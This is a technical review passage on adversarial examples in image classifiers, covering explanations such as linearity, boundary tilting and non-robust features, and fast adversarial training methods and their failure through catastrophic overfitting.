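With nine wrong classes, random guessing would give about 11% in the last column. The two columns together imply that softmax regression misclassified about 65% of the examples and the RBF network about 29%. The maxout network's mistakes thus had much in common with those of a linear classifier, though Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis does not explain all of them. The agreement also shows only that the two models respond to similar directions, not that the deep network is linear along them.

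*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) gives a newer example of a linear theory that predicts a network's behaviour. In the theory, error under attack rises as a linear classifier becomes more overparameterised (has more parameters relative to its training data). The same trend appeared in a two-layer ReLU network with 256 hidden units. That experiment used the same artificial data as the theory, so it does not show that the theory applies to photographs.

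### More pixels, same vulnerability

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the argument that many small changes add up. They agree that an attack's effect on the logit grows with the number of pixels, but point out that the logit may grow just as fast. In the 784-pixel example, enlarging the image to 200 by 200 pixels with the same weights would raise the attack's effect from 3.92 to 200. If the new pixels repeated the evidence in the old ones, the logit would also rise, from 2 to 102, and the attack would be no more dangerous.

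They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, with a little random noise added at both sizes. They trained a linear support vector machine on each version, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. To fool the classifiers on 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

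Their argument is strongest for enlarged images, because each new pixel repeats what its neighbours already show. In the random networks studied by Bubeck and colleagues, however, the weights are unrelated to the input, so the input's contributions to the output mostly cancel while the attack's add up. More dimensions therefore make these networks more vulnerable. For a trained network, the effect of higher resolution depends on how much new evidence the extra pixels carry and how the network weights them.

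Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. Its images are 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier ignored the left half and gave equal weight to every pixel in the right half. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes.

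Linearity in high dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. The same classifier shows why FGSM is an unreliable test of linearity. FGSM with any budget below 0.5 would leave the classifier's accuracy at 100%, so the measure in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* would detect no linearity, even though the classifier is exactly linear.

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021) argue in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* that high dimension isn't necessary for adversarial examples either. They fitted high-degree polynomials to two labelled points on a line. With one choice of polynomials, the predicted label switched back and forth between the points, even though the input had only one dimension and so there were no small changes across dimensions to add up.

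In their last objection, Tanay and Griffin doubt that the perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST can explain those that fool GoogLeNet on ImageNet, because the two look different. The MNIST perturbations are easy to see and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, while the ImageNet ones are invisible and look like noise.

### Boundary tilting

Their alternative starts from the fact that real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Training must separate the classes within that part, but it barely constrains the boundary elsewhere. The boundary can therefore pass very close to the images in directions in which they hardly vary.

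For example, suppose each image has two values. The first is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second is always 0. A boundary that uses only the first value is at a distance of 1 from every image. A boundary tilted by 81 degrees from this one still separates the classes perfectly, but its distance from every image is only 0.16. The shortest perturbation that crosses the tilted boundary changes almost only the second value, which contains no information about the class.

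The tilt reduces accuracy only a little, even if the second value varies slightly. Tanay and Griffin calculate the effect for normally distributed data whose variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data.

They measure vulnerability by the angle between a classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. Strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large weights, keeps this angle small. With weak regularisation, a classifier can tilt its boundary to fit a few awkward training images. This agrees with the effect of weight decay on the linear classifiers in the 2013 paper.

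The tilted-boundary account is compatible with linearity, because a tilted boundary can be flat. It adds a reason why some linear classifiers are much more vulnerable than others. But the mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and its extension to deep networks is less certain. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt from deep networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* also looks for a geometric cause, but attributes adversarial examples to the large number of dimensions in the sets of images that a network classifies as one concept.

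### Linearity and confidence

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to vary linearity directly. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, expecting smaller weights to weaken the effect of linearity. They then attacked each network with FGSM at a range of maximum perturbation sizes.

The accuracy curves of the different networks crossed repeatedly, so no amount of weight decay was consistently best, but the confidence curves were clearly separated. Li and colleagues conclude that linearity is related to high confidence in wrong answers, but that their accuracy results do not show that it causes the errors.

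Weight decay is a poor way to vary linearity, though. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, halving every weight divides all the logits by eight. The predicted labels and the boundaries between them do not change, and the network is just as linear as before, but its confidence falls. The pattern that Li and colleagues found could therefore come from the size of the logits alone.

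In another experiment, they replaced the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, so the outputs no longer had to sum to 1. This lowered confidence under attack. Accuracy was higher than with softmax for budgets below about 0.1 and lower for larger ones. Why networks make mistakes is again a separate question from why they are so confident in them.

### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data. They define a feature as any function of an image, and call it useful if it is correlated with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated with the label under the worst permitted perturbation, and non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds. On this account, an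 adversarial perturbation changes non-robust features that help classify images but that people can't see.

Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a new class at random, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly so that a normally trained network labels it "cat".
3. Store it with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
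4. Train a new network on a whole dataset made this way.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The training labels look random to a person, but the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

A small part of this accuracy could come from visible features, because the perturbation may alter them slightly too. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues therefore gave all images in a class the same new label, so every dog, for example, became a "cat". A network that learned from visible features would label ordinary dogs as cats and do worse than chance. The new network still got 43.7% right, so the perturbations must have contained information that applies to unaltered images.

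They also ran the reverse experiment, using a network trained to resist attacks to rebuild the training images so that mainly the features used by that network remained useful. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without an attack. This is a problem for the claim that linearity is the main cause, because changing only the data made a network more robust.

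Non-robust features also offer another explanation of transfer. Networks trained on similar data learn similar features, so a perturbation that changes those features will fool them all. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the second relabelled dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones whose normally trained versions were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The agreement between the maxout network and softmax regression fits both this explanation and the linear one.

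The two accounts can both be partly right, because non-robust features can explain why a particular direction is harmful and linearity can explain why one gradient is enough to find it. Montanari and Wu note that non-robust features are compatible with approximate linearity, and the formal model of Ilyas and colleagues is itself a linear classifier applied to features.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) puts examples that do not directly use non-robust features in a separate category, "adversarial bugs". Non-robust features also do not explain why a single gradient step changes the output of a random network, which has learned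 no features from data.

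## Training against cheap attacks and where linearity fails

In adversarial training, a network learns from images that an attack has just altered to fool it. The weights change after every batch, so old examples soon stop fooling the network and the attack has to run again. Training for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, takes 100 attacks per training image, compared with one per test image when testing a finished network. An attack's computing time therefore matters most during training.

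An ordinary training step takes one gradient evaluation, for the weights. One-step adversarial training takes about two, because the attack requires another, and training on K-step PGD takes about K + 1. Training on seven-step PGD should therefore take four times as long as training on FGSM. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, measured almost exactly this ratio on large image classifiers.

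The slowdown compared with ordinary training varies more. Retraining all the weights of one network took 2.26 hours without an attack and 13.50 hours with seven-step PGD. Retraining only the last layer took 0.71 hours without the attack and 11.98 hours with it. Ordinary training of the last layer needs no backward pass through the layers below, but the attack needs one to compute the gradient with respect to the image.

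### From a pool of examples to fresh ones

Szegedy and colleagues had only the L-BFGS attack, so they kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it, and mixed the pool into the training set. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error fell only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. These figures are for unaltered digits, so they don't show whether the network had become harder to fool.

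At 3,150 iterations per image, as in the earlier example of the L-BFGS attack, fresh examples for all 60,000 MNIST training digits would take 189 million gradient evaluations per epoch. FGSM needs 60,000. Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore attack the current network at every step. They minimised

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y)

which gives equal weight to the original image and its FGSM version. The FGSM error of a maxout network fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. The average test error on unaltered digits was 0.78%, compared with 1.14% for the same architecture without adversarial training.

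FGSM is exact for logistic regression, so training on its examples minimises log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − s)), where s is the margin and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues print a formula that multiplies the penalty ε‖w‖₁ by the label y, which would turn it into a reward for one of the two classes, but their description fits the version above.

The result resembles L1 weight decay, a penalty on ‖w‖₁, except that its effect fades once the classifier is confident enough. In the 784-pixel example, the loss under attack is 2.06 with a margin of 2 and 0.002 with a margin of 10, while weight decay would add the same penalty in both cases.

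### Fine-tuning on perturbations that are too large

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got a much worse result from training with FGSM. They trained existing networks for five more epochs on perturbed images only. The table shows the networks' test error on unaltered images afterwards.

| Network and data | Clean images | DeepFool examples | FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
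| Fully connected network, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples also increased the smallest perturbation that DeepFool could find, by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on NIN, while fine-tuning on FGSM examples sometimes reduced it.

The DeepFool paper attributes the loss of robustness after fine-tuning on FGSM examples to perturbations that were far larger than necessary and sometimes changed the digit. In a test of this explanation, fine-tuning with DeepFool's perturbations doubled and tripled in size also made the networks less robust. One enlarged perturbation made a 1 look almost like a 7, but the training set still labelled it 1.

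The experiment supports the explanation, but differences in training could also explain why the results conflict with those of Goodfellow and colleagues. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained on the same perturbed images for all five epochs and included no clean ones, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues generated new adversarial examples at every step and gave clean images half the weight.

### Beating the attack without becoming robust

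A network can have a low error rate under FGSM because it resists all small perturbations, or only because FGSM no longer finds the harmful ones. Kurakin and colleagues ran into this problem on ImageNet when they trained an Inception v3 network on batches of 32 images, half of them altered by a single step towards the least likely class. The table gives accuracy when each pixel can be changed by at most 8 brightness levels.

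| Attack | Normal training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Repeated steps away from the true class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

Training on one-step adversarial examples nearly eliminated the damage from the one-step attack but gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. Training on iterative examples took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. Mądry and colleagues later succeeded in training on iterative examples, using projected gradient descent (PGD) on smaller images.

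When Kurakin and colleagues trained on ordinary FGSM, which uses the true label, the network classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones. They call this "label leaking". FGSM's change to an image is simple and depends predictably on the true label, so a network can learn to recognise it. For a two-class linear model, for instance, FGSM adds the pattern ε · sign(w) to images of one class and subtracts it from images of the other. A second network that detects this pattern can infer the label from it without using the object's features.

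By their definition, a label has leaked if the network is right when the attack used the true label and wrong when it did not. They went back to the adversarially trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, at ε = 0.3, which is too few to explain the fall in FGSM error to 17.9%. Label leaking disappears with iterative attacks, and with one-step attacks that use the network's predicted label or its least likely class.

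A one-step attack can also fail because the gradient at the image is misleading, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose two networks classify an image correctly, and each makes an error when its loss exceeds 0.69. The table shows each network's loss along the direction of the FGSM perturbation, with distance measured in brightness steps.

| Position | −8 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
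| Loss of network A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Loss of network B | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In both networks the loss rises slightly just to the right of 0, so FGSM with a budget of 8 moves to 8, where the loss is lower than at the start. Both networks pass the test even though each has an adversarial example within the budget. Short gradient steps from the original image would find the peak in network A's loss. In network B they would stop at the small peak beside the image, so an attack has to start elsewhere, such as at −4, to reach the high loss on the left.

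One-step training measures the altered image's loss only at 8, so it rewards these surfaces as much as a flat one. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* calls such a solution a degenerate minimum. Surfaces like B's would explain why a random first step worked better there than a gradient step.

Transferred examples can reveal gradient masking, because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it. Examples made on the original maxout network caused a 19.6% error rate in the adversarially trained network, slightly higher than the 17.9% from attacking it directly. This small difference suggests some masking in the adversarially trained network, which was the first trained on FGSM examples.

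### Random starts

For some years PGD was the standard choice for adversarial training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived one-step training. Its method moves each pixel by a random amount of up to ε, computes one gradient there, takes a sign step of 1.25ε and clips the result to the budget. The random start takes almost no computation, and the network's robustness can no longer depend on the attack always starting from the original image.

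Later comparisons show how much time this saves. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with ε = 8/255, using one graphics card.

| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.64% | 0% | 0.57 |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32% | 43.34% | 0.86 |
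| FGSM with larger noise and no clipping | 81.21% | 45.17% | 0.58 |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 82.93% | 45.75% | 3.02 |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.53% | 48.33% | 2.34 |

Training with PGD took 2.7 times as long as training with randomly started FGSM, although PGD needs about 5.5 times as many gradient evaluations. Training time also depends on the implementation, since the version with larger noise was hardly slower than ordinary training.

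These accuracies come from the checkpoint that did best against PGD on held-out images. This choice hides what may happen later in training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also described the main failure of one-step training, catastrophic overfitting. At some point in training, the network loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within one epoch, while getting better at resisting the one-step attack.

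Random starts delay this failure or prevent it at small budgets, but not at large ones. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random starts and a budget of 16/255 collapsed in the 13th epoch.

| Checkpoint | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, ten steps |
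|---|---|---|---|
| Best against PGD | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% |
| Final | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% |

Someone who monitored only the first two columns would think training was going well.

The collapse is also easy to miss with a weak iterative attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tested a network during its collapse using PGD with only three steps of 2/255. Accuracy under this attack rose to 86%, while the ten-step version defeated the network.

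### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), proposed to prevent the collapse by keeping the loss nearly linear within the budget. Their method, GradAlign, adds the penalty

1 − cos(∇J(x), ∇J(x + u))

where both gradients are with respect to the image and u is random noise of up to ε per pixel. If the loss were linear over the budget, the two gradients would be equal and the penalty zero. For the gradients (6, −3, 2) and (6, 3, 2), the cosine is 31/49, or 0.63, and the penalty is 0.37.

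The penalty does not depend on the gradient's length, which is reasonable because FGSM does not either. When the gradient's direction hardly changes, FGSM finds a perturbation close to the worst one within the budget, so training against FGSM is close to training against the worst case.

GradAlign is a problem for the idea that linearity makes networks vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues expected that resisting adversarial examples would require more nonlinear models, but GradAlign's penalty helps the network stay robust by making the loss *more* linear within the perturbation budget. The two can be reconciled if robustness depends more on how steep the loss is than on how linear it is, because a nearly linear loss with a small gradient rises very little within the budget. Training on FGSM examples makes the gradient at the input small, and the penalty ensures that this gradient still predicts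 how the loss changes across the budget.

GradAlign adds considerable computation because training has to compute additional input gradients and then differentiate them with respect to the weights. In You and Lee's comparison, it took longer than ten-step PGD, so using a one-step attack no longer saved time. Zhao and Bagchi measured a smaller increase of 51% over plain FGSM.

GradAlign also failed at the larger budget of 16/255 in tests by Zhao and colleagues. Its best checkpoint had 33.12% accuracy against ten-step PGD, but all three runs collapsed to a final accuracy of zero. A heavier penalty might have prevented this while reducing accuracy on unaltered images.

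### Choosing the step from the curvature

*SORA* starts from the observation that a collapsed network may resist FGSM at one step size and fail at another. One network trained with ε = 8/255 had high FGSM accuracy for a step of 6/255 but much lower accuracy for a step of 2/255. The paper calls this "epsilon overfitting". Kurakin and colleagues noticed in 2016 that training with a fixed ε made networks robust only to that ε, so they chose a random ε for each image.

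SORA, the training method, assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic along the sign direction. Let p be the sign of the gradient g at the start of the step, and g′ the gradient at the altered image. The slope along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ at the end. Their ratio v = p·g′/‖g‖₁ shows how far the slope has fallen. If it keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero after a step of

α / (1 − v)

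where α is the length of the step already taken. L-BFGS estimates curvature from two gradients in the same way.

SORA replaces α with a fixed 0.02 and caps the step length at 2ε. With ε = 8/255, a ratio of 0.5 gives a step of about 10 brightness levels, and a ratio of −1, which means the slope has reversed, gives about 2.5. SORA then draws each colour value's step at random between zero and the resulting length.

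The estimate takes almost no extra computation because the backward pass that updates the weights already runs through the network at the altered image, and extending it by one layer gives g′. The estimate is available too late for the current batch, so SORA applies a running average of the ratio to the next batch. SORA therefore also assumes that curvature is similar across images and changes slowly.

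On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the longest permitted step in all but a few early batches. By its formula, this means the average slope after the step stayed above about 68% of its initial value, so the loss was fairly linear. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA kept adjusting the step. Training with it gave 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for FGSM with larger noise. The gap was much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 18.56% for SORA and 15.52% for FGSM.

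The paper also emphasises random variation in the step size, but in its tests on PathMNIST, most of the benefit came from the curvature estimate. Removing the estimate lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random draws lowered it only to 45.35%.

### A quadratic bound in the logits

You and Lee leave the attack alone and change the loss that training minimises. They make no assumption about how the loss curves as the image changes. They use a property of cross-entropy that holds for every network: as a function of the logits it is convex, and its curvature never exceeds ½. If an attack changes the logits from z to z′, this gives

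J(z′) ≤ J(z) + (z′ − z)·∇J(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

where ∇J(z) is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry.

If an attack on a cat input changes the earlier classifier's logits for cat, dog and fox from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 2 and 0, the three terms of the bound are 0.41, 0.58 and 0.50. They add up to 1.49, and the actual loss is 1.41.

For small perturbations, the middle term is approximately r·g, the rise in loss that the tangent at the image predicts. Minimising the bound therefore lowers both the predicted rise and the overall change in the logits. The bound covers only the perturbation that the attack found, so it does not certify robustness.

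The bound also requires the logits of the unaltered image, and computing them added 0.3 hours to most training runs. With the bound, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 45.17% to 47.00% for FGSM with larger noise, from 45.75% to 47.33% for GradAlign, and from 48.33% to 49.91% for ten-step PGD. The curvature of the loss with respect to the image also fell.

With Wong and colleagues' random-start method, however, accuracy fell from 43.34% to 38.48% under AutoAttack and from 84.32% to 71.13% on unaltered images. You and Lee suggest that this attack often produces misleading examples, which cause the bound to smooth the loss in the wrong places.

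### Starting from a robust network

Training with plain FGSM can be stable if the network is already robust. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned two transformers, which others had adversarially trained on ImageNet, on five smaller datasets. They used FGSM with no random start and no penalty, and saw no catastrophic overfitting at ε = 4/255 or 8/255.

A Swin transformer trained with FGSM was on average 0.39 points less accurate under ten-step PGD than one trained with seven-step PGD at the smaller budget, and 1.39 points less accurate at the larger one. Its accuracy on unaltered images was slightly higher. Under AutoAttack, which was run on two of the datasets, the average gaps were at most half a point.

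The remedies for catastrophic overfitting did not improve robust accuracy. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, it averaged 53.68% with plain FGSM, 53.28% with a random start and 53.68% with GradAlign.

This approach relies on the loss being close enough to linear within the budget at the start. Zhao and Bagchi found that FGSM and PGD produced similar perturbations for the same images at small budgets, but less similar ones at large budgets. FGSM training began to overfit at ε = 12/255 when all the weights could change, but remained stable even at 32/255 when only the last layer could. They suggest that the fixed layers prevent the network from reshaping its features to defeat the attack.

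Their fourfold saving does not account for the adversarial training on ImageNet needed to produce the robust network. Anyone who can download such a network still gets the saving.

### Hidden triggers or drifting weights

The bent loss surface explains how a network defeats FGSM, but not why training produces it so suddenly. Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack. In such an attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to respond to the pattern instead of the object. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak trigger for each class. This is close to label leaking, except that the network can still recognise unaltered images.

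To test the idea, they added a penalty that pushes each perturbation away from the recent average for its class. With random starts at 16/255, final accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from zero to 33.99%. But some other measurements fit the idea less well. After the collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, so any class-specific part must be small. FGSM perturbations for images of the same class were also less alike than PGD perturbations, although a shared trigger should make them more alike.

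They also found that collapsed networks had a few weights far larger than the average for their layer, so they penalised weights that differed from that average by more than about ten times its value. This penalty needs no extra pass through the network and makes no assumption about the loss surface. All three runs at 16/255 stayed stable, with 36.21% final accuracy under ten-step PGD and 15.70% under AutoAttack. Ordinary weight decay did not prevent the collapse, and clipping large weights did not reliably prevent it.

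Pan examined the collapse more closely by saving a plain FGSM network and a running average of its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the plain network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46%.

Pan then evaluated the model along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. With FGSM recomputed at each point, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness to PGD fell by 69% to 77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

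The remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalises differences between the logits of clean and altered images, much like the last term of You and Lee's bound. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest other fast methods and about 2 for PGD. On CIFAR-10, none of the four runs collapsed, while two of four did without resets. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, compared with 44.33% for PGD training and 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights, so averaging explains much of the advantage over plain PGD.

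Resetting failed with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifted too. This weakens the explanation, because Pan had measured the drift in networks trained this way. Pan's argument for resetting assumes that the drift has no consistent direction, which Pan accepts is false for plain FGSM. The average also necessarily lags, since it covers roughly the last 2,000 batches, but in 7 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from an earlier benchmark, the average never collapsed.

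The two papers disagree about where the damage is. Pan concludes that it is spread across the network. Restoring the groups of weights that had changed most to their values before the collapse raised accuracy under PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. If the damage were confined to a few abnormal weights, undoing the largest changes should have restored most of the robustness.

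This result does not refute Zhao and colleagues. Pan restored whole groups of weights that had changed by a chosen amount, while Zhao and colleagues penalised individual weights that were unusually large. Zhao and colleagues also used a budget twice as big and examined the network several epochs after its collapse, when outliers had had time to grow. Their penalty shows that preventing outliers can prevent the collapse, but not that outliers store it. A more direct test would restore only the outlying weights immediately after a collapse and measure how much robustness returns.

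Pan's measurements do agree with *SORA* that the linear approximation of the loss deteriorates first, while the network still resists PGD. In *SORA*, the gradients at the start and end of the attack step began to diverge about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Pan measured the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.
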